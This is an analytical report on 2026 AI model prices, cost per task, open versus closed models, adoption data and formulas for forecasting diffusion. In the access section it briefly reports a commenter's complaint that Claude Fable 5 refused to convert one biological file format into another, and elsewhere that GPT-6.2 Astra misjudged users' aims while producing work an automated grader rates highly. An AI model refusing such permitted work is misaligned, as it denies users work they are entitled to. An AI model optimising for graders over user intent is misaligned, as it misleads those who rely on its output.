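The advantage was clearer on AA-Briefcase, which tests models on office work using long sets of documents. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1,720 and Fable 5 a rating of 1,574, based on direct comparisons between models. On the usual Elo scale, a 146-point lead means winning about 70% of comparisons. Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task and Fable 5 cost $22.30. At two lower effort settings, Opus 5 cost even less and still beat Fable 5.

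### Late summer: the price cuts

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, by 80%. Input fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens and output from $6.00 to $1.20. Luna had cost about 21 cents per index task at launch, so the cut should have lowered that to about 4 cents, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro in June. OpenAI also cut Terra's price by 20% and soon afterwards offered 20% off Sol for three months.

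Meta charged even less to customers who let it train on their data. In an August 2026 blog post, Martin Alderson lists Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output on those terms, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 normally. Meta also gets their data in return, so the lower price doesn't show what the model costs to run.

The cost of computing rarely falls by 80% within weeks. Either much of Luna's original price was markup, or OpenAI found a much cheaper way to serve it, or it accepted a loss. Alderson attributed the price cut to spare computing capacity and better efficiency. He thought pricing power had passed to companies with spare chips. He also thought Anthropic, which was renting 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, was the leading developer least able to cut prices.

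Alderson also thought open models had come close enough to the frontier that most work with agents no longer needed a flagship model. He acknowledged that closed developers might instead make models that used so few tokens that the list price stopped mattering. In the autumn, OpenAI largely did this, and Anthropic was able to cut prices after all.

### Autumn: token prices and token use

Anthropic kept Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, but lowered the charge for cached tokens from $1.00 to $0.25 per million. An agent usually sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, and a provider can store, or cache, this text and charge less for reading it again.

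Fable 5.1 still cost more to use, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at:

- $3.14 for Fable 5
- $5.16 for Fable 5.1 at the old cache price
- $3.76 for Fable 5.1 at the new one

The cut in list price saved $1.40 per task, but the extra tokens cost about $2.02, so the bill rose by 20%.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, followed two days later at the same $10 for ordinary input and $50 for ordinary output. Its tokens cost considerably more than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used fewer of them, so its cost per task was only about 60% higher. On the revised index it tied with Fable 5.1 at 53 points but cost less than half as much per task, $3.26 against $7.63. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that every effort setting of Astra was on the price-performance frontier.

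Over the following weeks, closed developers released models cheaper than their flagships. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 4.8. Two weeks later it released Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50.

Anthropic cut the price of its most expensive line on 9 November. Fable 5.2 cost $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than Fable 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI made the same cut eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra and lowered its cached input price from $1.00 to $0.40. Flagship token prices were falling again after rising in the spring, though Fable 5.2 still cost more per token than Opus 4.8.

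### What the last three points cost in November

Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After OpenAI's November releases, the leading models that anyone could buy compared as follows:

| Model | Index score | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $8 | $40 |
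| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $10 | $50 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 but was still in limited release when Fable 5.2 came out. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task on this version of the index, so GPT-6.2 Sol cost about 94 cents per task for the same score. A company running a thousand tasks a day would have saved about $5,300 a day by switching from Astra to Sol.

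The cost of GPT-6.2 Astra can be estimated in two ways. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* relays OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a point of the new Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. If the ratio is the same on the index, Astra costs about $4.70 per task. The other estimate starts with the old Astra's $6.24. It takes off 20% for the lower token price and another 22% for shorter outputs, the reduction OpenAI measured on its own test of professional work:

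$6.24 × 0.80 × 0.78 ≈ $3.90

Both methods apply results from one test to another, so their estimates are rough. They suggest that Astra's five-point lead over Sol costs an extra $3 to $4 per task, making Astra four to five times as expensive.

Fable 5.2 leads Astra by three points only at its highest effort setting. One setting lower, it scores 62, the same as Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Users who pay more for the last three points are therefore paying mostly for maximum effort.

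On FrontierCode's programming tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High setting and $44.70, almost seven times as much, at Max, according to figures from Anthropic that Franzen reports. Max also scored lower than Xhigh, the cheaper setting between them. The extra effort did raise the score on the index, which covers much more than programming.

The last points were already the expensive ones in September. Artificial Analysis tested these models on the same version of the index:

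| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 | $0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 | $1.04 |

The last point cost over five times as much as each of the two before it. GPT-6 Astra's token use follows a similar pattern. On the November index, it scored 55 at high effort and 57 at max, but max used more than twice as many tokens and took 19 minutes per task instead of 8.

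OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. But it ran Astra at the second-highest setting and Fable at the highest, Max. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a different model had replaced Fable. If running Fable at High instead of Max reduced its cost by the same proportion as on FrontierCode, it would still cost about three times as much as Astra, rather than twenty times. Its score might also be lower at that setting.

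Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but on FrontierCode it cost $12.82 per task at its highest setting, while Fable scored about the same for $6.72. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and suggests having a cheaper model consult Fable when it gets stuck.

None of these costs include the buyer's own time. Mowshowitz writes that most users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were negative. It solved very hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and it was good at producing work that an automated grader would rate highly. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spends two minutes correcting a result, that adds $4, about as much as the task itself costs. A buyer might therefore reasonably pay more for Fable, even at a setting where the two models score the same.

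### The best buy at each budget

On 30 October 2026, Village, a company that sells data and research tools, published *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier*. The study found that a buyer's best choice was an open-weight model at 41% of budgets at the end of June, but at only 3% at the end of October.

Village estimated each model's capability from public benchmark results and its cost per task from what evaluators had paid to run it. It then set 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to three times the cost of GPT-5 at high effort:

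budget *n* = 1% × 300<sup>*n*/200</sup>, for *n* = 0 to 200

Each budget is about 2.9% larger than the one before. For each one, Village picked the most capable model within budget, then counted how often its pick was open.

Because the budgets rise by a constant percentage, small ones make up a large share of them. About 40% of the budgets are between 1% and 10% of GPT-5's cost, another 40% are between 10% and 100%, and the rest are higher. The result doesn't depend on how many buyers have each budget or how much they spend, so it isn't a market share.

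On this scale, 41% of budgets is equivalent to a tenfold range, such as from 2 cents to 20 cents. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best buy at nearly a third of budgets, and GLM-5.2 was the best buy at budgets just above those. By the end of October, the budgets where open models were still the best buy were equivalent to a combined range whose top is about 20% above its bottom, such as from 2 cents to 2.4 cents. Nearly all of these were among the lowest budgets, where Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash were the best buys.

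The result depends on the smallest budget included. When Village widened the range to between 0.3% and 1,000% of GPT-5's cost, the open share in October rose from 3% to 16%. Budgets between 0.3% and 1% make up about 15% of the wider range, so open models must have won almost all of those and almost none of the rest. Someone sorting millions of short messages might well have a budget that small, and for them an open model is still worth considering. Narrowing the range to between 3% and 100% of GPT-5's cost, or dropping models with few benchmark results, gave the same pattern as the main result.

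The choice of months also makes the fall look steeper, because June was a high point for open models:

| Open-weight share of budgets | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 6% | 7% | 26% |
| End of June | 42% | 7% | 41% |
| End of September | 19% | 52% | 20% |
| End of December | 32% | 30% | – |
| 31 October | – | – | 3% |

The share averages about 26% over the eleven quarters. October's figure is the lowest in the table, but the share was also only 7% for the first half of 2025, before DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised it to 52% by the end of September. Another good open release could raise it sharply again.

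The decline in open models is smaller when counted by model instead of by budget. In June, 8 of the 19 points on Village's frontier were open models, and in October, 5 of 21 were. The remaining open models were the best choice at their exact price, but a buyer with slightly more to spend could get a better closed model.

Village did this study itself and published it on a blog that promotes its product. It has no obvious reason to favour closed models, but its capability scores and costs are estimates, and both affect which model appears to give the most capability at a given price. The costs are also what evaluators paid to use models over the internet. A firm with its own chips may be able to run an open model for less, which it can't do with a closed one.

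Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, which provide a partial check on Village's main finding. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that four companies had models on its frontier for cost per task: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai, the developer of the open GLM models. On 17 November only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta remained, and OpenAI held most of the frontier. These results support Village's finding and extend it by over two weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in that period, but no Moonshot model was on the frontier. The check is partial because the index changed between the two dates, and because Meta publishes the weights of some of its models, so a Meta model on the frontier could be open.

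### Why closed models became the better buy

Village suggests that closed developers may benefit from distilling their own best models. A company with a strong flagship can train a cheaper model on that model's outputs right away. Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared only two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, which is consistent with distillation, but Anthropic could also have developed the two in parallel. Closed models' terms of service generally forbid competitors from training on their outputs. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing so anyway, but even they would have to wait until a model was on sale.

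Village also points out that closed developers release whole families of models. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families held 11 of the 21 points on the October frontier, from Luna at the bottom to Astra at the top. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also release models in several sizes. A family covers more budgets only if each member is better than the other models at its price, so releasing a family doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI's small models were so good.

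The third explanation is that closed developers can serve models more cheaply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handle enormous numbers of requests, which keeps their chips busy, and Google designs its own chips. Companies that host open models usually have less traffic. However, Village measured prices, so it doesn't show whether closed developers had lower costs or accepted lower profits. OpenAI's three-month discount on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that some of the low prices were temporary. If developers sold their small models below cost to win customers, prices could rise again, and open models would again offer the most capability at some of the budgets where they lost the lead.

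Competition from open models may have pushed closed prices down. Dsebastien reports that people on the forum Hacker News attributed GPT-5.6 Luna's 80% price cut to pressure from GLM-5.2. That is speculation by outsiders, but OpenAI did make its deepest cut to Luna, which competed most directly with cheap open models, and at first left Sol's price alone. Village's history also fits this explanation. The open share fell by about half or more within a quarter of each peak, as closed developers released cheaper models. If those developers were responding to open releases, open models account for part of what customers of closed models saved.

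## What prices and open releases imply for forecasts of diffusion

Forecasters who want to know when clinics, small firms or criminals will have a capability have to use falling prices to estimate the date. It is easy to calculate when these groups will be able to afford the capability, but people often start using one much later than that, and sometimes nobody will sell it to them.

### From a price to a date

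The wait for an affordable price depends on the first cost *C*, the users' budget *B* and the factor *d* by which the price falls each year:

years = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*d*)

Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a $50,000 job copying a web interface. A small firm that will pay only $500 has to wait for the price to fall 100-fold. That takes about 4.2 years if the price falls 3-fold a year, 2.9 years at 5-fold and 2.0 years at 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so the two shorter waits are more likely for work that resembles a benchmark.

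At *d* = 5, each tenfold cut in the budget adds only 1.4 years to the wait, so a student with $50 waits 4.3 years. Errors in *C* matter little for the same reason. If the first job actually costs $100,000, the firm waits only five months longer. Errors in *d* matter more. A forecaster who assumes 10 when the true rate is 3 will be more than two years too early.

The rate also depends on how the firm shops. If its costs fell by only 40% a year, like Zhu's market-wide index of token prices, it would wait nine years.

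The formula holds everything except the price constant. The table shows how the firm's wait changes, in years, when something else happens too.

| Case | *d* = 3 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls, nothing else changes | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| An open release cuts the price sixfold at once | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Each job needs two hours of human checking | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| The quality the firm needs doubles the cost each year | 11.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

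An open release can lower the price suddenly. If prices otherwise fall by a factor of *d* each year, a sixfold cut lets a firm afford a job ln(6) / ln(*d*) years sooner, or 1.1 years at *d* = 5, provided the cut comes before the firm could have afforded the job anyway. DeepSeek-R1's output cost 27 times less than o1's, and a cut of that size would save two years at the same *d*. But researchers measured *d* in markets where open models kept appearing, so it already includes the effect of ordinary open releases. A forecaster should add a separate price drop only for a release that is better or cheaper than usual.

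Human checking puts a floor under the price, because an engineer at $120 an hour doesn't get cheaper when chips do. If the floor is *F*, the price after *t* years is *F* + (*C* − *F*) / *d*<sup>*t*</sup>, and the wait becomes:

years = ln((*C* − *F*) / (*B* − *F*)) / ln(*d*)

Two hours of checking cost $240 and add about five months at *d* = 5. Four hours cost $480, leaving $20 for the AI, and add two years. With five hours of checking, the job costs at least $600, so the firm never buys it.

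The firm may also need better work each year, perhaps because its competitors' products improve. If this multiplies the starting cost by *r* each year, the price the firm faces falls only by a factor of *d* / *r* a year. At *d* = 5 and *r* = 2, the firm waits five years, and if *r* is as large as *d*, the price never falls. Buyers who always need the best model are worse off still, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record holder rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

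### When a gaming card is enough

Some users would rather buy a computer than pay by the task. Their data stays at home, and no company can monitor them or cut them off. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the best models in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. Its score tables include these matches:

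| Measure | Frontier model | First match that fits on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 | 8 months |
| LMArena (user preferences) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 10 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be somewhat longer in real work than on those benchmarks.

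Evidence from 2026 is thinner. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a future, more efficient model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 370 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Osman called his estimate conservative. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so his prediction implies that models running on one such card would trail the closed frontier by about two years, twice the upper end of Epoch's range.

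The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a similar delay for phones. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which can run on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval 23 months after GPT-4o's release. But HumanEval is the short coding test on which GPT-3.5 Turbo once beat GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence that the phone model could replace GPT-4o in general.

Higher hardware prices could lengthen these delays, because a model that fits on a $2,500 card is less accessible if the card becomes much more expensive. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second. He expects significant new factory capacity only in 2027 and 2028.

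The blog solresol, whose writer admits to a poor forecasting record, suggests watching capabilities spread from specialist systems to general frontier models, then to open-weight models, cheap or free services, local graphics cards and finally ordinary office computers. This order is plausible, but it describes only access, and a capability available on an office computer can go unused for years.

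### Cheap models that few people used

In 2025, developers used open models less than their prices and benchmark scores would suggest. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) shows this with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Between May and September, open models processed only 21% of tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4% of revenue. Yet that summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23, or 87% less, for open ones. The open models they used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on the GPQA benchmark.

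Nagle and Yue then compared models with similar prices and scores, using the equation:

log(tokens) = *β*<sub>P</sub> log(price) + *β*<sub>B</sub> × benchmark scores + *β*<sub>O</sub> × open + *ε*

Across several versions of the equation, open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00, but GPT-4.1 got orders of magnitude more use. The difference between open and closed models stayed large but lost statistical significance when the equation let the effect of benchmark scores differ between the two groups.

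They also simulated every user of a closed model switching to an open one that was both cheaper and higher-scoring, where one existed. In the simulation, the average price fell by about 70% and scores rose by 14%. Extrapolated to the whole market for 2025, the saving was $24.8 billion. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) presents this as value that organisations overlook. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

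The $24.8 billion figure is very rough. OpenRouter handles at most about 1% of the market, and its customers may be unusual. The comparison uses prices per token, so it overstates the saving from a cheap model that generates many more tokens. Nagle and Yue also point out that customers could have saved some of that money by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

They list ten possible reasons for the low use of open models but can't tell how much each matters. Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability and safety. Companies tune their instructions to the quirks of one model and want a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Some customers don't know that better models exist, or fear that a Chinese model will send their data to China even when it runs on their own computers. Managers may prefer a famous supplier, as they once preferred IBM.

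Forecasts of how quickly the use of open models will grow depend on why customers don't use them more now. If customers are misinformed, use could rise quickly once they learn the facts. If open models are less reliable, use should rise only when the models improve. If changing models is expensive, whether a customer switches depends on how much they use them. An 87% saving on a monthly bill of $200 is $174, which buys less than an hour and a half of an engineer's time. The same saving on a monthly bill of $200,000 is $174,000, which pays for a lot of rewriting and testing.

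### Open models in 2026

Companies' AI bills grew in 2026 as they began to use agents, which Matsuoka says consume about fifteen times as many tokens per request as human users. Agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter in February. According to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, businesses facing rising costs found that they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks, and moved some work to cheap Chinese open models.

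The shares changed dramatically. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, gives its figures in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* report figures from Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from Databricks, a data company with many large customers.

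| Platform | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late September 2026 | 60% | 26% |
| Vercel | End of 2025 | 7% | Not given |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | September 2026 | 71% | 23% |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7% | Not given |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 31% | Not given |

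Low use of open models in 2025 was therefore at least partly due to slow adoption. Customers still spent most of their money on closed models, and paid about four times as much per token for them as for open models on OpenRouter and eight times as much on Vercel. This suggests that they use cheap models for routine steps and more expensive ones for hard steps.

These customers also seem to switch models easily. Tunguz (2025) reports that DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from nearly 80% to 40% within 2025 as customers moved to Qwen and other Chinese models, although he cites the weak response to price on OpenRouter as evidence of closed developers' pricing power. Over six months in 2026, the number of models handling more than a trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter rose from 3 to 27. But OpenRouter and Vercel sell a service that makes switching easy, so they attract customers who want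 to switch. A hospital with a three-year contract and a model built into its records software may find switching much harder.

Token shares can also be misleading, because one popular model, or a few customers running agents all day, can move them by many points. In the week of 5–11 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A falling average price can be misleading too. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on Vercel fell by 23.2% in August, but that average would fall if customers moved to cheaper models, even if no model's price changed.

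Between June and October, open models stopped being the best buy at nearly all of the budgets where Village had ranked them first, but their share of tokens on Databricks quadrupled between July and November. Perhaps companies that decided in the summer to switch to open models only finished in the autumn. Some may also have wanted control over their data, or had budgets below the range Village studied. If the delay explains most of the increase, some of these companies will move back to closed models in 2027.

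### Do organisations set the pace?

Weekly token use on OpenRouter grew about 330-fold between January 2025 and late September 2026, while the average price customers paid fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. Weekly customer spending therefore rose about 60-fold, from roughly $400,000 to $23 million.

The number of firms using AI grew far more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose only from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, although the price of a given capability falls by about two thirds in eight months even if the annual decline is only fivefold. Cheaper tokens seem to have increased existing users' consumption far more than the number of firms using AI, although OpenRouter also gained customers from other services. If the Census share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half of all firms in early 2031, including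 firms that use AI only to write job advertisements.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers an explanation for this kind of gap. In their account, someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to adapt their jobs, rules and training to it. However fast the technology improves, the later steps can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power. Where mistakes can kill, firms and regulators also want experience from small trials before they allow larger ones.

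Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the fast early uptake of chatbots refutes the view that AI will diffuse slowly. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that comparisons with the spread of personal computers don't account for how much more a computer cost. A free chatbot should spread faster than an expensive machine, so its popularity is weak evidence that people will quickly reorganise their work around it.

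The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people mostly cite slow diffusion to excuse what the models can't do. Companies hire people all the time, even though new employees are expensive to train and may be bad at the job. An AI as capable as a good employee would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the work. Patel argues that if firms aren't buying AI labor in large numbers, it's because current models lack abilities that human workers have, especially the ability to learn on the job.

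The fast adoption of AI in programming fits both explanations. Mint reports that demand for Anthropic's Claude Code was so strong in spring 2026 that the service had frequent outages, even though it was expensive. Companies evidently adopt AI quickly when it does valuable work well, as Patel would predict. But programmers can also test AI output immediately and often choose their own tools, so they face fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

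Comparing workplaces with access to the same models gives a better, though anecdotal, test. In comments on a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, a technical lead said his job was almost unrecognisable from 18 months earlier. An employee of a state agency replied that nothing there had changed. Another commenter, who works close to the public sector, said that work computers block all the usual AI models and offer a government chatbot that can't act as an agent. That person mostly edits text at work, which chatbots have done well since GPT-4. Neither missing capability nor price can explain the delay there.

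Each explanation is probably right about some jobs. The difference between them matters most for forecasting what happens after models improve. If Patel is right, use will rise sharply soon after AI can learn on the job, but if organisations set the pace, even a model that can do everything an office worker does will take many years to spread.

### When money can't buy access

In some of the most important cases of 2026, developers or governments decided who could use a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, but that version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions. People outside these groups cannot buy the same access, whatever their budget.

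Governments can also withdraw access after a launch. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls that led to its suspension. The government lifted them on 30 June, according to Matsuoka. The list price hadn't changed, but for 18 days customers couldn't buy access at any price. Even after that, paying for Fable 5 didn't guarantee access to everything it could do. Mint reports that some users objected to its guardrails, and one Astral Codex Ten commenter complained that it wouldn't even convert one biological file format into another.

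The formula therefore gives only one of the dates a forecaster needs. A firm starts using a capability on the latest of three dates:

date of use = latest of (affordable, permitted, organisation ready)

If the job becomes affordable in 2.9 years but the firm needs five years to reorganise, use begins in year five, and doubling *d* does not change that date. For a restricted hacking capability, the price may already be low enough, and the date when use begins depends on when the developer relaxes its rules or someone publishes an equivalent model.

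If the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reported on hacking tasks applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026, though AISI warned against assuming that it would. Restrictions can still be worthwhile, because a few months may be enough to repair the most important software. But once an open equivalent has been released, nobody can suspend it as Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

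### A premium segment by 2030

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, published one of the few forecasts with explicit assumptions about price. He expects closed models to be like luxury cars by 2030. They would still be better than the alternatives, but mainly customers with unusually difficult or risky work would pay for them. Cheap open models would do the routine coding, drafting and searching.

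This follows from how he expects training costs to develop. The leaders increase the compute in a top training run 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory stays scarce. A run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 then costs:

- with normal memory prices: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)<sup>4</sup> ≈ $18 billion in 2030
- with a continuing shortage: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)<sup>4</sup> ≈ $38 billion in 2030

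The cost of training an open model further to reach the previous frontier is $40 million in 2026 and falls by 40% a year, to about $5 million in 2030. These rates are assumptions, and small changes in them compound over the four years.

Matsuoka considers two possibilities for the price of the best models. Under "sticky" pricing, it stays constant because contracts, legal requirements and habits keep customers from leaving. Under "coupled" pricing, it stays at seven times the price of ordinary models, so the two fall together. If the price of ordinary models drops from $1 to 10 cents, the best models still cost $7 under sticky pricing but drop to 70 cents under coupled pricing. Coupled pricing gives customers with small budgets the newest capabilities much sooner, but leaves the leading developers less money for the next training run.

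His five scenarios combine these possibilities with different rates of growth in demand:

| Scenario | Probability | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of older chips dominate | 25% | Low running costs of paid-off chips set the price of ordinary models |
| Demand absorbs all the new chips | 20% | Scarcity keeps prices firm |
| Closed models handle the hard cases | 18% | Premium prices hold |
| Crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly, premium prices fall, or both |
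| Rival blocs restrict each other's models | 12% | Western closed developers regain pricing power |

The probabilities are Matsuoka's judgement. He raised his estimate of the chance of a crash from 15% to 30% before settling on 25%. He developed the paper with Claude and used ChatGPT's comments on drafts, which he discloses because he assesses the prospects of the companies that make them.

The evidence so far favours sticky prices. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of OpenRouter's revenue from 11% of its tokens. Matsuoka proposed treating a cut of more than 30% in flagship prices as a sign that coupling had begun. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each cut theirs by only 20%. The price of performance equal to that of slightly older models fell much faster, as with GPT-6.2 Sol.

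Matsuoka's account of the ordinary market has held up less well. He wrote that open models had effectively caught up for most work, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 don't support this, and by October small closed models were usually the better buy. The ordinary market may well become as cheap as he expects while closed developers keep a large part of it.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, also expects a few closed companies to dominate the frontier, as a few do in cloud computing. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in 5 to 10 years. Open models would create more value in total, but many companies would share the revenue. His forecast requires the leaders to keep charging well above cost, so it is closer to Matsuoka's sticky case.

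The essay *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* depends less on what the leaders charge. It argues that as models improve, more and more tasks reach a point where extra intelligence adds little, so cheaper models, many of them open-weight, can do those tasks. From April 2026 to April 2029, the price of a fixed capability would fall 27-fold at *d* = 3 and 125-fold at *d* = 5. The forecast is therefore reasonable for access by users who can pay about a hundredth of the original price. It is much less certain for actual use, or for the spread of the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

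### Scott Alexander's diffusion gap

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, forecast the delay in use directly in 2026. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He gives no 75% estimate because he expects other changes to make the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

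He also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. One commenter multiplied the two 25% figures to get a 1 in 16 chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030. This assumes the two events are independent, but an AI that arrives surprisingly early might also spread surprisingly fast, or meet more resistance because nobody has prepared for it.

Under Alexander's definition, the gap starts when AI is intelligent enough, even if it costs far more than the people it could replace, so any time spent waiting for the price to fall is part of the gap. *AI 2027* avoids this by requiring its "superhuman coder" to be cheap enough to run in many copies.

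The access formula shows how large that part could be. If the first AGI costs ten times as much as a worker and its price falls fivefold a year, it matches the worker's cost after 1.4 years. If it costs a hundred times as much, that takes 2.9 years, almost all of the three-year gap. A chip shortage could lengthen the wait, because doing half of all knowledge work would take enormous computing capacity. Anthropic already struggled to meet demand for Claude Code in 2026.

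Price alone can hardly explain a gap of ten years. If prices fall fivefold a year, the first AGI would have to cost almost ten million times as much as the worker it replaces for the gap to last that long. If they fall threefold a year, it would still have to cost about 59,000 times as much.
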